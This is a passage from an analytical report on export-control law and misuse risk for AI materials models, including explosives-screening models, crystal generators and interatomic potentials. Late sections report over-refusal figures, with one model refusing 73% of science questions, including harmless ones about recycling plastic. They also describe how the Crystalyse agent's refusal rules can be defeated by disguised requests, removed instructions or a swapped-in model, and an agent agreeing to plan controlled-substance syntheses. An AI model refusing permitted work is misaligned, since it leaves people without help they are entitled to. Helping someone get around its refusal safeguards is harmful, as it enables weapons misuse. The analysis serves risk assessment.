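Counting the DFT calculations behind the training data would not change the result. OMol25 took 6 billion core hours. At a generous 50 billion operations per second per core, that is about 10²⁴ operations, or 1% of the threshold. The rule used computing power as a rough sign of general ability. A specialised explosives model can take very little computing power to train, so a threshold of this kind would not cover it.

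The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would rescind and replace the rule, and told officials not to enforce it. The formal rescission came 18 months later, when a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed most of the old framework, including entry 4E091, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

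The new rule has no equivalent control on weights. Instead, it requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity, across all such customers of a data centre. Meta used up to 256 H200 chips to train the small UMA model. At roughly 15,800 units each, those chips total about 4 million units, a third of the limit. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough capacity to train a similar model without reaching the limit, if the data centre had few other such customers.

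### The European Union

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, exempts technology "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research". Its definition of the public domain is similar to the EAR's definition of published material, but adds that copyright restrictions alone do not take something out of the public domain. This makes it easier to argue that a list under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence is exempt.

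The EU's research exemption is narrower than the American ones. It covers work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily aimed at a practical goal, whereas ITAR's also covers applied research. A European team screening molecules for better explosives would probably not qualify. Explosives made for military use are also on a separate EU military list, which national governments enforce through their own licensing.

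The EU's AI Act probably imposes few or no duties on these models. It excludes models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and systems used exclusively for military purposes. MatterGen and UMA are open to commercial users, so the research exclusion may not cover every use. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply only to models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

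The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The upper estimate of UMA's training compute is slightly above that threshold, but UMA outputs only physical quantities such as energies and forces, so it appears to fall outside the definition. However, the guidelines are not binding, and a court could read the EU AI Act differently.

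### The Genesis Mission

Future government-built models may have different access rules. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to build AI models for science using federal data and supercomputers. The order requires the department to set strict procedures, in line with classification and export-control law, for vetting outside users and giving them access to data, models and computers. This suggests that access to at least some models will be controlled, but the order does not specify which weights will be public, and it leaves room for open releases like those Los Alamos has already made of its general chemistry models.

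### Three releases under US law

Some conclusions follow directly from the regulations, while others require a judgement that no regulation spells out:

| Release | Settled law | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| List of stable crystals | An unclassified list that anyone may download and pass on is outside the EAR | GNoME's non-commercial licence does not change this, and the list is not technical data under ITAR |
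| Weights of a universal potential | Unrestricted public weights, such as MACE-MP-0's, are outside the EAR | UMA's gated weights are still subject to the EAR but need no licence for most countries |
| Dataset of predicted explosives | Data that the responsible agency has approved for unlimited release need no ITAR licence | Without approval, sending the data abroad may need one |

Even if GNoME's ban on commercial use counted as a restriction on dissemination and made its crystal list subject to the EAR, the list would most likely be classified as EAR99. Scientists in most countries could still download it without an export licence. Thousands of the listed crystals contain plutonium or neptunium, but their computed structures do not show how to produce either metal.

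A potential's legal status depends on how its developer releases it. Research results become subject to the EAR once the researchers decide to keep them proprietary. Any copy of GNoME's unpublished potential in the United States is therefore probably subject to the EAR, while MACE-MP-0 is exempt. Sanctions law can still apply to exempt files. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* warns that sending even public information to an embargoed country may require a licence, which may be one reason Meta excludes some countries.

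The explosives dataset is the hardest case. The clearance of the Los Alamos screening paper may not cover it. If reviewers have approved the data too, the data are exempt from ITAR licensing even if nobody ever posts them. If not, much depends on whether a molecule that exists only in a computer can be a military item. Category V describes explosives as "solid, liquid, or gaseous substances or mixtures", which suggests that it cannot. But technical data include information required for design and development, which normally happen before the explosive has been made.

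The performance test makes the problem worse because the Los Alamos predictions had an average error of 275 metres per second on the last batch of new molecules. A molecule with a predicted velocity of 8,600 or 8,800 metres per second could therefore fall on either side of the 8,700 threshold.

The answer also depends on who produced the data. A US university could publish a similar dataset as fundamental research if it had accepted no restrictions on publication. Los Alamos cannot use ITAR's fundamental research provision because it is not a university, so it needs government approval to publish anything that counts as technical data. Separately, the Defense Department can withhold export-controlled data in its possession under its *Withholding of Unclassified Technical Data from Public Disclosure*, which could matter if one of its own laboratories built an explosives model.

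## Why materials models are treated as low-hazard, and whether the reasons hold

Export lawyers worry about explosives data, but most developers of materials models don't discuss misuse. When a conference requires them to, they often answer that the question does not apply. Some of their reasons are good, but they apply better to some kinds of models than to others.

### What developers tell conferences

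NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to attach a checklist to their papers. In one item, authors state whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models that have "a high risk for misuse". They answer yes, no or not applicable, and justify the answer in a sentence or two. "Not applicable" means that the paper poses no such risks.

Wang and colleagues, who pruned the MACE models, answered "not applicable" and wrote that atomistic models for materials simulation "pose no high risk for misuse". *MCSA* (2026), a paper on another interatomic potential, gives the same answer on the grounds that physics and materials science carry no such risks. *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) comes with a dataset and a toolkit, and reports no foreseeable misuse of either. *CrystalREPA* also answers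 "not applicable", because the project uses existing benchmark datasets.

Two papers answer "no" instead. *CTF4Nuclear* (2026), which describes a framework for testing models of fission and fusion, calls its data benign and its reactor designs suitable only for producing energy. *KnowMol* (2025) presents a language model for molecules. Its developers hope users will follow the licences of the underlying data and model, and say open release makes comprehensive safeguards difficult. Unlike the other papers, *KnowMol* treats safeguards as hard to provide rather than unnecessary.

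These examples are not a survey, so they cannot show how common each view is. They are also weak evidence that anyone studied the risk. The conference tells authors that "no" and "not applicable" are not grounds for rejection, so they can dismiss the question in one line without penalty. The question's examples are language models, image generators and scraped datasets, so someone who has built an interatomic potential could reasonably conclude that it does not apply to them.

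Wang and colleagues seem to have read it that way. In a longer statement on broader impacts, they argue that simulation tools have no use in surveillance, disinformation or decisions about people. That is true, but any harm from a materials model would take other forms. They add that pruning creates no misuse risks "beyond those already inherent to molecular simulation", but don't say what those are.

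Other authors do acknowledge a risk. In *Migration as a Probe*, Cao and Clancy (2025) answered "not applicable" on safeguards because their models describe a single doped crystal. But under broader impacts, they wrote that better potentials could speed up the discovery of dual-use materials, including some relevant to defence. The answers are compatible because the first concerns the models they trained and the second concerns the method, which other groups can apply to any material.

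Three papers on crystal generation and prediction go further. *Open Materials Generation with Inference-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people could apply targeted design to materials with harmful safety or security implications. *Symmetry-Breaking De Novo Crystal Generation via Markovian Jump Diffusion* (2026) gives a similar warning and calls for safety screening. *Quantitative Assessment of Crystal Structure Prediction* (2026), a benchmark paper, is the most specific. It names "toxic or energetic compounds" as a possible misuse and judges the risk limited, because someone would still have to make and characterise any predicted structure. None of the three statements describes a safeguard the developers put in place.

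### Structures and recipes

The output of a crystal generator or an interatomic potential does not include starting materials or the steps for combining them. A person with no training in chemistry could therefore do very little with it, which is probably the most intuitive reason for treating the models as safe.

The reason depends on structure models staying separate from models that plan syntheses, which researchers are already building. In *MSP-LLM*, Noh, Na and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models to plan the synthesis of inorganic solids. One suggests starting materials for a given chemical formula, and the other arranges standard operations, such as mixing, heating and sintering, into a sequence.

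| Task | First suggestion matches the published recipe | One of ten suggestions matches |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing starting materials | about 73% | about 96% |
| Ordering the steps, given the starting materials | about 8% | about 33% |
| Complete plan | about 7% | about 24% |

A plan that differs from the published one might still work, so these figures may understate how useful the plans are. But even a matching plan is incomplete, because Noh and colleagues do not model the atmosphere or the equipment, and a user would need another model to predict processing conditions. Accuracy also falls for rare starting materials. General language models did much worse on the second task. GPT-5.1, given 40 worked examples, included the published sequence among its ten suggestions less than 3% of the time, though newer models may do better.

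The distinction between structures and recipes still holds up fairly well for inorganic crystals, but it is weaker for molecules. Noh and colleagues point out that synthesis planning is more developed for organic compounds, whose reactions follow better-defined rules. Most military explosives are organic compounds.

They answered "not applicable" on the checklist because their models only output synthesis plans. If a structure is low-risk because it is not a recipe, a model that outputs recipes should need a different justification. The answer is probably right for the ceramics and battery materials they have in mind, but it suggests that authors rely more on the field's general reputation than on what a particular model produces.

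### Making and testing the material

Good evidence supports the benchmark paper's argument that synthesis is the real obstacle. Microsoft's team succeeded with one of the four MatterGen crystals it tried to make, and Di Gianluca and colleagues obtained three new ordered compounds from 34 attempts. Explosives are harder still, because the work is dangerous and chemists abandon most new candidates early. A longer list of candidates does not make synthesis easier.

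However, the same obstacle limits the benefits. A developer who expects a generator to speed up battery research but not research on hazardous materials needs to explain the difference. One plausible explanation is that many laboratories can make and test a battery material, while few can safely handle a new explosive. But weapons laboratories have the facilities to do so. They may also gain the most from a good filter, since every test they avoid saves money and spares their staff a dangerous procedure.

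The difficulty of synthesis is therefore a strong reason not to worry about individuals and small groups, but a much weaker one for established explosives programmes.

### Who would want a new explosive

Most attackers do not need a new explosive, because known ones are destructive enough. Better performance per kilogram matters to an engineer designing a missile within a weight limit, but much less to someone who wants to cause harm. Under Kapoor and colleagues' method, the existing risk is high and a new compound adds little to it.

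For explosives, this may be the best argument for treating models as low-hazard, and it applies even to models built to find new ones. But it addresses only the novelty of the compound. A new explosive may be missing from lists of controlled substances, and officials can apply the performance thresholds in US law only after someone has measured its performance.

States are the most likely to want new explosives, and the largest military powers have their own programmes. The Los Alamos screening study and the Chinese work on EMFF-MACE both came from such programmes. Some of these programmes also pay for general-purpose tools. *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) is about the reliability of potentials in general, and it credits the US Office of Naval Research's energetic materials programme with making the work possible. The researchers used public training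 data for one of the potentials they studied and plan to publish their own model's weights.

A government that pays for the development of potentials does not depend on a university or a technology company to release one, so an open release gives it little. But that funding also indicates that explosives researchers find general potentials useful, so these tools do have some relevance to explosives.

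The argument is also stronger for the United States and China than for a smaller state with competent chemists but little computing power. Free weights trained on a dataset as costly as OMol25 could save such a state a lot of money, even if it still had to run its own calculations on explosives.

### How far the harm spreads

The worst outcome of a single misuse is much smaller for a materials model that helps someone develop an explosive than for a model that helps someone design a virus. A pathogen can reproduce, so a single release could infect people on other continents. An explosive charge is used up when it detonates, so to do ten times the damage, an attacker needs roughly ten times the material or many more separate attacks, and each requires money, storage and transport.

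This comparison justifies lighter rules for materials models than for the most capable biological ones. It does not show that the risk is negligible, since conventional explosives kill many people every year. It also applies only to the physical harm and not to the model weights, since any number of groups can use the same weights.

Toxic and radioactive materials cannot reproduce, but they can contaminate an area for years. The argument that harm from materials stays local is therefore weaker for them than for explosives.

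### The stability argument

Another reason is that GNoME and MatterGen search for stable crystals, which lie on or near the convex hull. This technical choice excludes explosives as a side effect, because they lie far above the hull and do damage through the energy they release as they decompose.

A rough calculation shows how large the gap is. By convention, one gram of TNT releases 4.184 kilojoules. One mole of TNT weighs 227 grams, each molecule has 21 atoms, and 1 eV per atom is equal to 96.5 kilojoules per mole of atoms. The energy released is therefore

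(4.184 × 227) / (21 × 96.5) ≈ 0.47 eV/atom.

TNT is estimated to lie nearly five times as far from the hull as the least stable crystal in MatterGen's training data. TNT's true distance is probably somewhat larger, because an explosion does not leave every atom in its lowest-energy product. MatterGen's training crystals lie no more than 0.1 eV/atom above the hull, and the crystals on GNoME's list no more than 0.001 eV/atom.

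The gap is wider when measured by weight, because inorganic crystals often contain heavy metals. A crystal with the composition of TaCr2O6, the oxide that Microsoft's team made, has an average atomic mass of about 42. At the 0.1 eV/atom limit, it could release at most 0.23 kilojoules per gram by decomposing, about one eighteenth as much as TNT. It would also decompose into other solids, without producing the rapidly expanding gas that makes an explosion destructive.

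In its data summary card for MatterGen, Microsoft (2025) explains that it limited energy to emphasize stability, and left out certain elements and large unit cells to fit the model's intended scope and keep the computation feasible. The second explanation also gives a reason for the missing radioactive elements, which the model card left unexplained. Neither exclusion was chosen for safety, although the energy limit does work as a safeguard against explosives.

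The limit applies only to the training data, and a generator trained on stable crystals can still produce unstable ones. *CrystalREPA* reports that crystals from a version of MatterGen trained on the smaller MP-20 dataset lay 0.148 eV/atom above the hull on average, and that those from another generator, CrystalFlow, averaged 0.198. Most of these outputs are probably failed attempts at stable crystals, with atoms in implausible positions, rather than compounds that anyone could make.

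### Where the stability argument stops

The argument does not extend to universal potentials. As *CrystalREPA* explains, generators learn mostly from stable or nearly stable crystals, while potentials also learn from distorted, high-energy arrangements like those in OMat24. A potential also returns an energy for any arrangement of atoms the user supplies, however unstable.

Fine-tuning weakens the argument further. Cao and Clancy studied how a chromium atom moves through antimony telluride, a layered crystal of interest for electronics. DFT put the energy barrier at 0.34 eV. The results for three MACE models were very different:

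| Model | Error in the barrier |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the team's own data | More than 4 eV |
| Released general model, unchanged | About 0.7 eV |
| Released model, fine-tuned on 5% of the data from simulations at 600 kelvin | 0.16 eV |

The fine-tuned model also lost some of the general model's accuracy on long-range forces. One atom moving through a telluride is much simpler than a detonation, and potentials for explosives have needed far more data. Still, the result shows that the developer's training data does not reliably indicate what other people can make a model do.

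The convex hull also doesn't show how a crystal reacts with other substances. Magnesium metal lies on the hull for pure magnesium, which doesn't include oxygen, but it burns fiercely in air. The argument therefore doesn't cover fire or corrosion hazards.

Stability also doesn't make a material less toxic. Many compounds of lead, cadmium and arsenic persist in soil and water because they are very stable. A search for stable crystals could turn up a toxic one as easily as a harmless one. This matters more for accidents than for deliberate attacks, since a chemist may synthesise a promising compound before anyone knows how poisonous it is. A toxicity check on generated candidates would take little computation compared with the DFT calculations that developers already run, at least for elements with well-known hazards.

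### The 2022 toxicity experiment

The best-known warning about generative models in chemistry came from drug discovery. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a system that proposed drug-like molecules and normally avoided toxic ones. As an exercise, they set it to favor toxicity instead, and it proposed new molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (2023) describes the alarm that followed and notes that, for safety reasons, nobody could test whether the molecules were as toxic as predicted.

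Without that test, both sides can still argue their case. The experiment showed that redirecting a beneficial tool took very little effort, but not that the predictions were correct or that anyone could have made the molecules. Both familiar defences, that knowing a structure is not the same as knowing how to make it and that synthesis is hard, apply to these molecules as much as to crystals.

One response from researchers, summed up by the title of *Censoring chemical data*, is to alter or withhold the sensitive part of a dataset before sharing it. *Quantum for Good and the Societal Impact of Quantum Computing* (2024) favours controls on access. It calls on the industry to apply safeguards to generative AI and high-performance computing in chemistry now, and to quantum computers later, to make it harder for malicious users to get the computing power.

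*Assay2Mol* (2025), which describes a drug-design tool, acknowledges that someone could use the tool to generate toxic molecules, but notes that toxicity data are already public and that people can use them to steer many existing models. If so, restricting a single tool would achieve little. This argument is fair for any individual release, but it overlooks how risk builds up across releases.

The main lesson for materials models is that the user chooses the target, as anyone can by fine-tuning MatterGen. The practical difference from drug discovery is the data available. Drug researchers have gathered toxicity measurements for decades and published many of them, while good data on explosives are scarce and Los Alamos has not released most of its screening dataset. Someone who wanted to repeat the drug-discovery experiment with explosives would find data harder to get than a model. Censoring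 or withholding data is therefore more promising for explosives than for toxicity, where much of the data is already public.

### Why language models face stricter rules

Companies that offer general language models often forbid users from seeking help with high-yield explosives. In 2025, Anthropic added these explosives to the prohibited weapons in its usage policy, and Meta's Llama policies prohibit weapon development more broadly. MatterGen and MACE-MP-0 have no such rule, and the papers on EMFF-2025 and EMFF-MACE don't state one either.

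The stricter rules mainly reflect concern about beginners. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) quotes a US government concern about "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper also quotes a passage on abilities that some people want developers to remove from models, which mentions explosives alongside those weapons.

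A language model suits a beginner because it answers ordinary questions with instructions and can explain whatever the user did not understand. A user of an interatomic potential must already know which atoms to put where, which simulation to run and how to interpret a table of energies. *Assay2Mol* makes a related argument that its tool is less likely to produce explosives than a model that accepts free-text requests, because the tool builds its prompts from descriptions of biological tests. The paper does not formally test this, but the reasoning is sensible, and it applies even more strongly to a program that accepts only atomic coordinates.

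A chemist in a weapons programme has little use for a chatbot's introduction to explosives but may well have a use for a good interatomic potential. Language-model policies are not designed to stop such a person. It is largely defensible for a chatbot to refuse a question about an explosive while a laboratory publishes a potential for 20 of them, because the two tools help different people and the experts who can use a potential already have other resources. The papers on explosives do not discuss misuse at all, which is harder to defend.

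Strict rules also have drawbacks. In *Forbidden Science*, Noever and McKee (2025) put 512 scientific questions to four language models, mostly about controlled substances rather than explosives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of them, Grok-2 refused 20%, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 10%, and a Mistral model refused none. Newer models have replaced all four, so the figures are out of date, but they show how much a refusal rate depended on the developer's choices. Some of the questions were about recycling plastic, where a refusal would hardly protect anyone.

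A refusal rule for a potential would be cruder still, because the program would have to infer a user's purpose from the positions of atoms that occur in both drugs and explosives. A user who runs the weights privately could also remove the rule. Removing the relevant training data would not fully prevent misuse either. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* points out that users can supply missing information in their prompts, and the equivalent for a potential is fine-tuning. UMA successfully relaxed explosive-like crystals even though Meta had excluded energetic molecules from part of its training data.

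### Agents and robotic laboratories

AI agents weaken the case for lighter rules, which depends on materials models and language models being separate products with separate users. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes agentic systems, which plan and carry out research on a computer, from self-driving laboratories, which choose, run and analyse physical experiments in a defined field. King argues that researchers can already automate the individual parts of science and that the remaining problem is joining them. King also warns that such systems could link scientific reasoning "directly to dangerous physical actions".

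The agent described in *Crystalyse* (Nduma, Park and Walsh, 2025) already combines an openly released potential, MACE-MP-0, with OpenAI's o3 language model, a program that checks chemical formulas, and a crystal generator. A user types a request, such as one for a better sodium battery cathode, and within about five minutes the agent returns candidate crystals with calculated energies. It runs on hardware from consumer laptops to workstations. The user doesn't need to know how to set up a simulation, and that requirement was much of the reason for thinking that potentials were useful only to experts.

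The developers recognised the problem and wrote refusal rules. The agent should reject direct requests for explosives, toxic heavy metals and ingredients of chemical weapons, look more closely at ambiguous requests, and help with legitimate safety work such as fire-resistant ceramics. This is unusual among materials tools, and the test results show how much the exact wording of the rules mattered:

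- With the original instructions, the agent refused only 12% of openly dangerous requests.
- A revision aimed at safety raised this to 62%, but the agent then treated physically impossible requests as safety hazards.
- The final version refused every openly dangerous request and handled the impossible ones correctly. Disguised requests still succeeded about a quarter of the time.

Nduma and colleagues scored these versions on 28 prompts covering 14 categories, so each percentage is based on only a few requests. A more serious limitation is that the rules are part of the language model's instructions, and the source code is public. MACE-MP-0 calculates an energy whether or not the request is dangerous, so anyone who runs the same tools without those instructions also runs them without the refusals. The design also lets users substitute another language model, which may be less cautious.

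Crystalyse designs inorganic crystals but does not make them, so it would contribute little to an explosives project. The concern is that similar agents with better tools could contribute more. An agent that combined a screening model, a literature search and a synthesis planner would weaken the argument about recipes. If it could also operate a laboratory, it would weaken the argument about synthesis too. Developers who rely on both arguments should not treat them as independent, because the same technology could undermine both.

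*Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023) examined an early version of this problem, using a language-model agent that could plan and run experiments. The researchers asked the agent to make illegal drugs and known chemical weapons, but did not carry out any of the syntheses. It agreed to some of the requests for controlled substances. The researchers concluded that fully monitored cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions to equipment someone else operates, are safer than machines connected directly to a remote user.

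Their advice is still useful, although the model they tested is now dated. The operator of a cloud laboratory sees what a customer orders and can refuse to make it, regardless of which model planned the work or how that model is licensed. Chemical suppliers are in a similar position. These physical checks become more valuable as agents improve, and they do not depend on recalling model weights that people have already copied.

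Robotic laboratories are also specialised, so progress in one field does not automatically transfer to another. A-Lab, whose claimed new materials are still disputed, mixes and heats powders, whereas a laboratory for explosives would need remote handling, blast protection and permission to operate. Governments and large contractors are most likely to build one, so automation would probably help established programmes well before it helped individuals. The host of a language model, by contrast, already has to deal with individuals, but it can monitor their requests, which the Cambridge group cannot do for users of MACE-MP-0.

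The table shows whether each reason holds for three kinds of model: crystal models such as GNoME and MatterGen, universal potentials such as MACE-MP-0 and UMA, and explosives models such as EMFF-MACE and the Los Alamos screening network. It covers the models as people use them today, without a capable agent or a robotic laboratory.

| Reason | Crystal models | Universal potentials | Explosives models |
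|---|---|---|---|
| The output is not a recipe | Holds, though synthesis planners are improving | Holds, since the output is energies and forces | Holds, but experts can do more with the output |
| Making and testing are difficult | Holds | Holds | Holds for individuals, weak for weapons laboratories |
| Known explosives are enough for most attackers | Holds | Holds | Holds, except for states that want better performance |
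| States have their own programmes | Holds | Mostly holds, though free weights could help smaller states | Holds for large programmes, weaker for smaller ones |
| The harm stays local | Holds for explosives, weaker for toxic materials | Holds for explosives, weaker for toxic materials | Holds |
| The model favours stable materials | Holds for explosives, irrelevant to toxicity | Does not apply | Does not apply |
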